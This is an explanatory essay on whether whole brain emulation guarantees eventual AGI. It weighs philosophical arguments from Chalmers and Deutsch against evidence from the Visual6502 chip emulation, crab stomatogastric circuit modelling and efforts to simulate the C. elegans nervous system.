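# Does Whole Brain Emulation Guarantee Eventual AGI?

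## The argument from brain emulation to inevitable AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches humans across the range of intellectual tasks. Whole brain emulation is one proposed route to it. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so, but the idea is still influential in arguments about the future of AI because it seems to guarantee that AGI will come eventually. The reasoning, which can be called the backstop argument, is that human brains are physical objects that already have general intelligence, so if machine learning and every other method stalls, somebody can still scan a brain and run the result on a computer.

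The computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira gives a typical version of the argument in an essay for the Portuguese retail group Jerónimo Martins. He writes that AGI is possible at least in principle because evolution has already produced general intelligence once, and that "if everything else fails" we may be able to simulate a brain in detail. Fabiano's *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, argues more firmly that since whole brain emulation seems feasible, human-level AI must be feasible too. It is easy to go from saying that human-level AI is feasible to saying that AGI is bound to happen.

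Some academics think AGI has already arrived and so doesn't need brain emulation as a backstop. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, though they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary. The philosophy site Daily Nous discusses their article in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The argument from brain emulation still matters to people who hold AGI to a higher standard, and to anyone who wants to know whether AGI was ever avoidable.

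### Neurons, wiring and missing numbers

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron collects signals from other neurons and, when its voltage rises high enough, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike, which travels along a thin fibre to other neurons. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength and a sign, which is whether it excites the receiving neuron (makes it more likely to fire) or inhibits it. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Researchers have had a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986.

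A connectome cannot run as a model until a programmer fills in many parameters, such as how strong each synapse is, how quickly each neuron loses charge, and at what voltage it fires. Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes, which show the shape of the wiring in fine detail but very little of its chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chemistry matters because the receptors at a synapse and the ion channels in a neuron's membrane help to set these parameters.

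The parameters also change while the brain is working. Activity leaves lasting changes in synapses and neurons (plasticity, the basis of learning). Chemical signals also alter how neurons and synapses behave (neuromodulation), often spreading well beyond the wired connections. A model with perfect wiring but fixed parameters would leave out both processes.

### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop, sets out the standard three-step plan for emulating a brain.

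The first step is scanning, in which technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice in enough detail to see the parts that matter. With present methods, this destroys the brain. The second step is translation, in which software aligns the images, traces each neuron through the stack, finds the synapses, identifies the cell types and estimates the parameters. This produces a database of the brain's parts and a mathematical model of how they behave. In the final step, a computer runs the model. The running brain needs something to sense and move, so this step also requires a simulated body or a robot, and an environment.

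Zanichelli and colleagues also propose recording the brain's activity before the scan, while the animal is alive. They would use the recordings to fit the parameters that anatomy leaves open and to check the finished model against the real brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed among their main uncertainties how much of a neuron's function researchers could infer from an image of its structure. That question is still open. If the structure doesn't reveal enough, the whole plan gets much harder, because researchers can't go back and record more activity from a dead brain.

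The plan is attractive as a fallback because it seems to require little theory. On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, an emulator needs the low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but not an account of why a patch of cortex is organised as it is or how any of this adds up to intelligence. For example, if rhythmic firing across regions matters for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm whether or not anyone knew to look for it. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the method as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". So a failure to discover the principles of intelligence, which is how people usually imagine AI research getting stuck, would not prevent emulation.

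The roadmap qualifies this by stating that emulation cannot succeed without some functional understanding, because researchers have to know which data to collect and how to tell a good model from a bad one. It predicts that they will need broad knowledge of low-level biology but rather little knowledge of top-level phenomena. That is less than a theory of mind, but it still requires neuroscience that did not exist in 2008.

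### Simulation and emulation

The words "simulation" and "emulation" often serve as synonyms. Here they mean different things, and Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version of the difference. Write the state of a brain at time *t* as *x(t)*, its inputs as *I* and its outputs as *O(t)*. Two rules describe it:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, for how the state changes, and *O(t) = g(x(t))*, for what comes out.

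A model has its own states and its own rules, *F* and *G*. It is a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It is also an emulation if *F* is the same rule as *f* once the model's states are paired with the brain's, so that the outputs match because the inner workings do.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions and produce convincing new entries. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one. The difference arises because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote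 it, so very many different "writers" fit the same text.

They also set minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation, graded along seven dimensions: accuracy of the connections, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, detail within each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. They define "whole brain" as at least 90% of the neurons. A model can meet all these requirements and still resemble the brain poorly, because faithfulness is measured separately.

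The backstop argument needs only an approximate emulation. A strict match is out of reach because even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise and its behaviour is something the original could have done. AGI also doesn't require emulating a particular person. The relevant success criterion in their roadmap is the "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning ability without preserving anyone's memories. Because this criterion includes learning, a model with frozen synapses would not meet it.

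AGI does not require emulation, since a simulation that did everything humans can do would qualify. The backstop argument relies on emulation because copying the causes of human abilities is supposed to reproduce all of them, including the ones nobody thought to test.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this line of thought into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of human level or above, which is close enough to AGI, and reasons as follows:

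1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He appeals to biology to support the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception.

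He gives two reasons to think we will be able to emulate the brain. First, computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough is a way of emulating the machine. Second, science keeps improving our understanding of biological machines and our ability to simulate them, with no limit in sight.

The step from emulation to AI is mostly a matter of definition. An emulation, as he uses the word, replicates the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, and a system that behaves with human intelligence counts as AI. He stipulates that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour is the physical outputs a system produces. He defines it this way because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any mental life.

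In the argument, "before long" means within centuries, which makes the claim far more modest than forecasts like that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2030. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to his critics, Chalmers sketches how the centuries might go: one to simulate cells, their connections and their plasticity well, another for whatever else inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout turns out to matter, and a third for bodies and surroundings. He calls these estimates "seat-of-the-pants". He also rests his case for human-level AI mainly on emulation, and now treats a companion argument, based on evolution, as secondary.

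A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers names disasters, such as a nuclear war that wrecks the technology; disinclination, in which people don't care to build AI; and active prevention, in which people decide that AI is a bad idea and block the research. He deliberately keeps the category narrow, because if anything that prevented AI counted as a defeater, the conclusion that AI will come unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

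In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater or might show that the capacity was never there, and adds that the choice matters little for his purposes. In the reply, he lists resource limitations among the defeaters. The choice matters a great deal for the backstop argument, because if resource limits are defeaters, every line of the argument could be true in a world where emulation costs more than anyone will ever pay and no emulation ever runs.

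Philosophers have raised several objections to the argument. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thinks both are wrong, but adds that even if Penrose is right about the physics, AI need not be a conventional computer, and engineers could build devices that use the same processes. This reply defends the possibility of AI but weakens emulation as a backstop, because ordinary computers would no longer be enough. John Searle objects that an emulation might behave like a mind without having one, but it would still count as intelligent under the argument's behavioural definition. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical might influence the brain in a way that no model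 could capture. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the question entirely settled.

### What the physics leaves out

The premise about capacity is the weak point for someone who wants a guarantee. Even if we fully accept the support from physics, it shows only that some computation would reproduce a brain, not how large a computer that would take. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which one might model a brain, from abstract information-processing modules at the top, through networks of spiking neurons (level 4), electrical detail within neurons (5) and chemical concentrations (6), down past proteins and single molecules to quantum interactions (11). The computing power required rises steeply with the level of detail. The argument from microphysics applies most directly to level 11, which they warn may be fundamentally infeasible.

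Emulating a brain also requires measuring its starting state, from which the simulation works out what happens next. Quantum theory limits such measurements. One can prepare a quantum system in any permitted state, as Deutsch (1985) notes in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, but measurement cannot in general reveal what state a given system is in. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that this limit on scanning, more than computing power or theory, could be the main obstacle to a quantum-level emulation.

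Hardly anyone proposes to work at that level. In an informal poll of participants at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6. At those levels the argument from microphysics is no longer conclusive, because the modeller leaves out most of the microphysics. Whether that is safe depends on what the roadmap calls scale separation, which means that the large, slow processes are not sensitive to the details of the small, fast ones.

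Some systems can be emulated without reproducing their finest details. A computer's logic does not depend on the exact currents in its transistors, so one computer can emulate another without modelling the electronics. Turbulent fluids are different, because nobody can predict the large-scale flow without following the small eddies. In brains, a simple rule for each synapse's effect on signals may be able to replace all the molecular machinery inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no usable level below which the details can be ignored. Whether it has one is a question about biology that general truths about physics and computers cannot answer.

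### Deutsch and universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. His argument, made in an essay for *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished in shortened form, does not depend on brain scans. Some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything that the laws of physics require an object to do, in as much detail as one likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". Brains obey the laws of physics, so some program can do what a brain does.

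Deutsch proposed the principle behind this in his 1985 paper, which claims that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. He offered it as a claim about nature, on a par with the laws of thermodynamics. An ordinary digital computer cannot satisfy the principle in classical physics, because quantities vary continuously and the machine can only approximate them. He described a quantum computer with idealised, unlimited memory and argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle.

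Deutsch has since written that he proved universality in the 1980s, in a passage quoted by the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Nielsen's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (2015) is more cautious. It considers a version of the principle in which a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy, and reports that nobody had yet derived this from the laws of physics, partly because physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity. Even for established physics, researchers had shown how quantum computers could efficiently simulate several simple quantum field theories, but not the full Standard Model of particle physics, which covers ordinary matter. Nielsen thought a proof for the Standard Model was plausible within a few years, but knew of no complete analysis for general relativity. The case that a program could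 in principle do what a brain does is still strong, but in 2015 it rested on a principle that nobody had fully proved. Even an efficient simulation of a brain could require a great deal of computation, because efficiency concerns how the computation needed grows with the size of the system, and a brain simulated atom by atom is a very large system.

Universality also provides no method for finding the program. Deutsch believes the obstacle is philosophical, because nobody can write an AGI before understanding how people create new explanations. He says in the *Aeon* essay that neither computer science nor neurophysiology will provide that understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom propose copying the program from a brain without it. Deutsch's argument that the program exists and the roadmap's description of a way to get it together make the backstop look very solid, but neither shows that anyone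 will have the resources to do the copying.

### Three claims of different strength

"Brain emulation is possible" can mean at least three things, and much of the backstop's appeal comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim is that emulation is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature forbids it. Universality supports this, and so does the view that the brain is a machine. A stronger claim is that people could do it with instruments they can build, measurements they can make on actual tissue, and computers and budgets that some project might really have. The strongest claim is that it will happen. The summary of Deutsch and Siskin's talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* describes AGI as inevitable though very hard, but Deutsch's argument from universality only supports the claim that AGI is possible. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, also separates feasibility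 in principle from feasibility in practice, and suspects that optimism about emulation is misplaced.

Experiments can test some of these claims much better than others. Whether emulation is possible in principle is hard to test directly. Deutsch points out about his own principle that a universal computer has infinitely many possible programs, so no experiment could show that they all fail to simulate a given object. Evidence can still accumulate indirectly. If careful emulations of small nervous systems kept going wrong in ways that no added detail could fix, people would start to wonder whether brains do something uncomputable.

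Experiments can't settle whether emulation will happen, because that also depends on funding, wars, laws, and whether anyone still wants an emulated brain once it is possible. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, lists four conditions for a first human emulation: enough computing power, a project with the budget to buy it, a scanner that can handle a whole human brain at the necessary resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. He estimates arrival dates on the assumption that the problem of interpreting the scan has a solution, and says the probability that it has none "cannot be estimated".

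Experiments can do much to test the remaining claim, which is about realistic resources. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, another LessWrong post, roughly estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with one to two billion dollars' worth of components. That would be a large but conceivable project. A harder question is whether the scan would contain the information the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom break this question down into assumptions that researchers can check on small systems: that scale separation occurs at a useful level, that the parts at that level are simple enough to model accurately, that a practical computer can run them all, and that the brain and a few parts of the body suffice without the rest. They call for test cases with known answers, against which researchers can check both a scan and the model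 built from it.

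## A microchip and a crab's stomach circuit compared

An old computer chip is a good test case because engineers know how it works and what it should do. The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in the Atari 2600 games console. Its designers laid it out by hand, and the paper drawings are long gone, according to the blog post *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. Anyone who wanted a circuit diagram had to reconstruct it from the chip itself, much as neuroscientists reconstruct a connectome from brain tissue.

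A small team got the microchip running from its wiring diagram in their spare time. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls part of a crab's stomach, also has a detailed wiring diagram. It has only about a hundredth as many parts as the chip, but nobody can work out what it will do from its wiring alone.

### From photographs to Space Invaders

*Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how the Visual6502 project recovered the diagram. The team photographed the surface of the chip through a microscope, stripped it down to its silicon base and photographed that too. They then drew polygons over the images to mark the wires, the regions of conducting silicon and the contacts between layers. The overlaps between these shapes show where the transistors are, so the team could use simple geometry to turn the drawing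 into a netlist, a list of every transistor and the wires it connects. They made eight errors among more than 20,000 components and corrected all of them as they went.

According to Visual6502's *F.A.Q.*, this took one person about six weeks, and the simulation software took many more months. The team also spent about two months trying to automate the tracing, but fixing the tracing software's mistakes was more work than drawing the polygons by hand.

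The simulation treats each transistor as a switch. The voltage on one of a transistor's three terminals determines whether current can pass between the other two. As the Visual6502 wiki explains, every wire is either high, low or floating (connected to neither power nor ground). When an input changes, the program works out which switches open or close, updates the wires, and repeats until the circuit settles. It ignores resistance, capacitance and delays, and uses a few crude rules to make up for this. For example, when two floating regions join, the region with more components sets the voltage, a rule that Visual6502 calls "completely non-physical".

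With a model of the Atari's video chip added, the simulation draws the screens of original games, but very slowly. A single pixel can take several milliseconds, according to James (2014) in *Sim2600*. Peter Monta, a contributor to the project, then adapted the netlist to run on a reprogrammable chip at the original speed of about a million cycles per second. He plugged this chip into a real Atari in place of the processor, and it ran *Space Invaders*. Another contributor, Ingo Korb, ran a test suite on this version. According to the Visual6502 wiki, it passed on every official instruction and failed on 16 unsupported ones.

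Hobbyists usually call a program an "emulator" if it imitates a chip's documented behaviour, and the Visual6502 team says its model is not one. But the model is an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because it produces the chip's outputs through the same internal causes.

### Why the chip's diagram was enough

The team did not have to measure how each transistor behaved. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, count 3,510 transistors in the netlist, all of one physical type. Engineers already knew how that type responded to an input, so one rule covered every transistor. The transistors also don't change with use, so a netlist made from a switched-off chip was still correct for a running one.

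The chip's digital design also helped. If a wire that should be high has a slightly low voltage, it still counts as high, so small errors disappear at the next switch instead of building up. This is the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom hope to find in brains. The 16 failures fit this explanation. According to the wiki, the unsupported instructions make the real chip behave in an essentially analogue way, so the fine details matter and the simple switch model stops working.

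Finally, the builders could tell whether they had succeeded. Programmers knew the chip's instruction set well, test suites for it already existed, and the team could check whether a game looked right on the screen while getting the simulation to work. There is no manual for a nervous system, and researchers who later tried to emulate one have had to devise their own tests.

### Neuroscience methods applied to the chip

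Jonas and Kording used the simulation to test whether standard neuroscience methods would explain a processor to someone who did not already understand it. They treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's "behaviours", and ran only the start-up of each because the simulation was slow.

One experiment copied lesion studies, in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors implement simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need during start-up and another didn't, so it would be naive to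 conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though those examined had no direct role in setting it. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor, though physically there is only one. A statistical method for detecting how regions influence one another identified some of the links correctly and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of the patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Those are real features of the chip, but finding them does not explain how it processes information.

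These results give some support to the idea that a brain could be copied without being understood. The simulation ran perfectly even though none of the methods came close to recovering the organisation that electrical engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and adders form part of a processor. But Jonas and Kording point out that the simulation was possible only because somebody knew what a transistor does. Connectomics does not yet provide equivalent knowledge of what neurons do.

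The experiment also shows how weak some tests of a brain model would be. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms and a frequency spectrum much like those of brain recordings. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated while larger groups were strongly coordinated, which is also true of neurons. A brain model that reproduces these statistics may therefore still be as unlike a brain as this games processor is.

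Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. They also concede that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one simple operation. Even so, most of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse than a brain.

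### How the crab's stomach keeps time

The stomatogastric ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which filters food, repeats about once a second, and the gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth inside the stomach that chew food, repeats about every ten seconds. Physiologists have worked out the ganglion's connections by recording directly from its neurons, because there are so few of them and the same ones can be recognised in every animal. These recordings provide information that an electron microscope does not, such as whether a synapse excites or inhibits. The chemical synapses between neurons in this ganglion all inhibit. Many of the neurons also have electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from one cell to another.

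Every chemical synapse in the pyloric circuit is inhibitory, but the circuit can still be active because a neuron called AB fires in bursts on its own. Electrical synapses tie AB to two PD neurons, so the three fire together and inhibit the LP and PY neurons. When the burst ends, LP and PY rebound, meaning that they fire because the inhibition has stopped. LP recovers and fires first because it receives mainly fast inhibition, which wears off quickly, while PY receives more of a slower kind. After PY fires, the AB and PD neurons burst again.

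So even this small circuit depends on how its neurons behave over time. A list of connections isn't enough to predict the rhythm, because a modeller also needs to know that AB bursts without input, that LP and PY rebound, and how long each kind of inhibition lasts.

### Changing the circuit without rewiring it

Those properties change. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides, can reach a neuron from nearby cells or through the blood. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* (Fyon and Drion, 2026) describes how a modulator binds to receptors on a neuron and sets off chemical reactions inside it that change how much current passes through some of its ion channels (pores in its membrane). A neuron that was firing steadily may then start to fire in bursts. Modulators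 can also strengthen or weaken synapses, and their effects last from seconds to hours.

In the stomatogastric ganglion, every neuron and synapse can be modulated. A synapse visible in the anatomy may have no effect until the right modulator is present. Electron microscope images of the wiring don't show which cells a modulator will reach or how it will affect them. This kind of signalling outside synapses is also a problem for models of the roundworm.

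Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, studied a neuron called LPG, which normally fires only in time with the pyloric rhythm. They bathed the crab's ganglion in a neuropeptide that one of its natural inputs releases, and silenced the LP neuron, which that input inhibits. LPG then joined both circuits without growing or losing any connections, alternating short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and long bursts in time with chewing. It also began to coordinate the two circuits. Pyloric cycles became shorter during LPG's long bursts and longer when a chewing neuron called IC was active, and both effects disappeared when the experimenters killed LPG with light.

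Gnanabharathi and colleagues also cut the nerves that bring modulators to the ganglion from elsewhere in the nervous system. In seven of 19 preparations, the pyloric rhythm stopped or became too weak and irregular to analyse, although every connection inside the ganglion was intact. Adding the neuropeptide restored the rhythm.

A wiring diagram therefore shows which circuits are possible, and the modulators present at a given moment help determine which of them the animal is using. The diagram is still valuable because it rules out many circuits and shows experimenters where to look. To predict activity, they also need recordings, the properties of individual neurons, and some knowledge of the animal's chemical state.

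### Two neurons and one parameter

Simple arithmetic shows how one unmeasured number can change what a circuit does. Suppose that neurons A and B each receive a steady drive of 12 units and that each inhibits the other with a strength of 2. Each neuron also builds up fatigue as it fires. A's firing rate moves quickly towards

*12 − 2 × (B's rate) − b × (A's fatigue)*,

or towards zero if that is negative. A's fatigue drifts slowly towards its own firing rate. B follows the same rules with the letters swapped. The parameter *b* determines how much fatigue slows a neuron down.

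If A's rate rises slightly above B's, A silences B. A's fatigue then rises until it equals A's rate, *r*. At that point *r* = 12 − *br*, so *r* = 12/(1 + *b*). Once B has recovered from any earlier fatigue, it receives 12 − 2*r*.

If *b* is 0.5, A settles at a rate of 8. B's net input is then 12 − 16 = −4, so B stays silent permanently.

If *b* is 2, A slows down towards a rate of 4, which would leave B with a net input of 12 − 8 = +4. Before A gets that far, B's input rises above zero and B starts to fire. This inhibits A, which reduces the inhibition on B, and B quickly takes over. B then slows down while A recovers, until A takes over again, and the circuit oscillates indefinitely. This happens only if *b* is greater than 1.

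The two circuits have identical wiring, down to the strength of each synapse, so even a perfect connectome would not distinguish them. Real neurons have many properties like *b*. Experimenters have connected pairs of living stomatogastric neurons through a computer that injects the currents an inhibitory synapse would produce. They could greatly change the period of the rhythm by adjusting the amount of a single ion-channel current, without changing the artificial synapses.

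Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) studied this kind of circuit on a much larger scale in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*. They used a model of two mutually inhibiting neurons that help time a leech's heartbeat, varied eight parameters, and simulated more than ten million versions. The results fell into ten groups, including circuits that spiked, circuits that went silent, and circuits in which the two neurons behaved differently from each other.

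### Twenty million model circuits

Because the parameters matter this much, an important question is whether an emulation would need an exact measurement of every one. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how exact the values have to be by simulating every combination of a limited set of parameters in a model of the pyloric circuit. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one for the AB and PD group, one for LP and one for PY.

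They used five versions of the AB/PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY, all with different ion channels. They also varied the strengths of the seven synapses, from zero up to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), which is enough to dominate the receiving neuron. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and the three leading to PY had six. The total number of circuits was

*5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000.*

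About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test using recordings from 99 lobsters, which have the same rhythm. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, and required each circuit to fall within the normal range on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. Every one of the 150 possible combinations of neurons could produce a normal rhythm with suitable synapses.

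To see whether circuits with nearly identical output would have similar parameters, Prinz and colleagues picked three normal circuits (one fast, one medium and one slow) and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found sets of 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Even within these sets, most synapse strengths varied over the whole range they had tested. Only the synapse from LP to PY was tightly limited across the normal circuits, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in 0.1% of them. This synapse is also weak in living animals.

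The same database shows that the synapses determine little by themselves. Prinz and colleagues give examples of circuits with identical synapse strengths but different neurons. In one, LP fires continuously while the other neurons are silent. In another, the neurons burst in the wrong order, and in a third, the rhythm is normal.

This is encouraging for the backstop argument, which does not need an exact copy of anyone's brain. If many sets of parameters give the same behaviour, the modeller only has to find one. However, nearly 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, so the parameter values have to suit each other. The search also took several months on a cluster of computers, for only three neurons. Trying every combination of five strengths for just 30 synapses would mean simulating about 10²¹ circuits, so larger models need a better way to find good values.

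The results also come from models, so they may not show how animals are built. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary this widely. Later modelling has supported the more modest conclusion that quite different models can produce the same rhythm. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, for example, a set of model pyloric circuits with the same firing order had seven of their 15 parameters spread over more than 94% of the allowed range.

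Models that behave alike in normal conditions may behave differently when conditions change. Fyon and Drion simulated 200 stomatogastric neurons that had different ion channels but fired in much the same way. They applied the same kind of modulation to all of them, changing two types of channel to switch the cells from steady firing to bursts. The cells then adjusted their channels to restore their usual calcium levels, as real neurons do. Some kept bursting, some stopped, and others ended up in states that no real neuron would be in. The outcome was much more reliable when Fyon and Drion made the modulation respond to each cell's activity, which they think is closer to the biology. So exact channel values may be unnecessary if an emulation includes the mechanisms that regulate them, but those mechanisms add to what it has to model.

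It also matters which parameters are wrong. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports tests on 100 pyloric models that produced similar output from different parameters. The rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels. This is a difficulty for connectomics, which reveals more about synapses than about ion channels.

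### Using recordings to fill the gaps

One way to find the missing parameters is to record some of the neurons and adjust the model until it matches. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that this is difficult because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has independent features, so many different settings fit the same data. A model can match every recorded neuron and still work by a different mechanism from the real circuit. A connectome might help by ruling out most of the wrong models.

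*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) tested this with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the "teacher", stood in for a brain. The other, the "student", had the teacher's connectome but not the parameters of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. The researchers trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers used real wiring from fruit flies, one from the circuit that controls movement in the larva and the other from the circuit that tracks which way the adult's head is pointing.

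Recording a small number of neurons was enough for the student to predict the others well above chance. Students without the connectome failed. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing together, and not on the size of the network. If ten thousand neurons mostly rise and fall in five shared patterns, recording a few of them reveals a lot about the rest. The theory also identifies the most useful neurons to record, so an experimenter would not have to choose them at random.

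If this holds for real brains, it removes one of the worst fears about emulation, that modellers would need to measure every neuron individually. But the test was easier than the real problem. Both networks were artificial, so the student started with the right kind of equations, and predicting activity well above chance is a lower standard than reproducing it accurately. A human brain could also require many more recordings. A circuit that tracks the direction of a fly's head has a simple job, so its activity can be simple too. AGI requires a model that can do everything people do, and nobody knows how many independent patterns of activity that involves.

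## The roundworm and forty years with its wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed it as a laboratory animal in 1963. In 1986, after thirteen years of work, John White and his colleagues at Brenner's laboratory in Cambridge published a map of its nervous system, according to a history compiled by OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the worm. The hermaphrodite, the sex that most laboratories study, has exactly 302 neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) reports about 2,300 synaptic connections between them. Every neuron has a name and appears in every worm, so researchers can combine results from different animals.

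If a wiring diagram were nearly enough to emulate a brain, somebody should have emulated this worm decades ago. Computers have been able to simulate 302 simple model neurons for about as long as the diagram has existed. The worm's behaviour is modest, though not trivial. It crawls, feeds, looks for mates, flees from danger, and can learn to associate a certain temperature with food.

The 1986 map had flaws. White's team assembled it from five worms, as Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) explains. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in the map of the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming, without good reason, that a few neurons were typical of the rest. Anatomists have since closed the gap and mapped more worms, but the better maps have not produced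 an emulation. The researchers also found that the wiring differs somewhat between individuals, as Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) note in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*.

### Attempts to simulate the whole worm

The first serious attempt was NemaSys, which began at the University of Oregon around 1997. The plan covered the body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. The team published four papers on pieces of the model but never finished the full model. The Perfect *C. elegans* Project in Tokyo released an initial report in 1998 and nothing more.

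Hiroshima University's Virtual *C. elegans* project got further in about 2004. Its simulated worm backed away when poked on the head, as a real worm does. But the researchers did not know the strengths of the connections, so they used a machine learning algorithm to find values that gave the right response. As with the crab's pyloric circuit, many different sets of values can produce the same behaviour, so finding one that makes the simulated worm back away is little evidence of the values in the real animal.

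OpenWorm began in 2011, a year after the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. His co-founders included Stephen Larson, then a neuroscience graduate student in San Diego. By 2018 more than 90 people in 16 countries had contributed without central funding, according to the project's own review, *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

The volunteers built two main programs. One, c302, turns the connectome into equations for the electrical activity of neurons and muscles. The other, Sibernetic, models the worm's soft body and the fluid or gel around it. When c302 activates a muscle, Sibernetic calculates how the muscle pulls on the body and how the body moves.

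Sarma and colleagues say that people often asked them when the simulation could be turned on. They answered that prototype code already let the connectome drive the body, but in too little detail for biological research. In the version they describe, the programmers set the neurons' voltage patterns by hand and the software calculated what the muscles would do. Signals passed only from the nervous system to the body, so nothing the virtual worm touched could affect its neurons. The team wanted to replace the hand-set patterns with realistic models of ion channels, but electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's channel types. For the others, they planned to use measurements from similar channels in other species.

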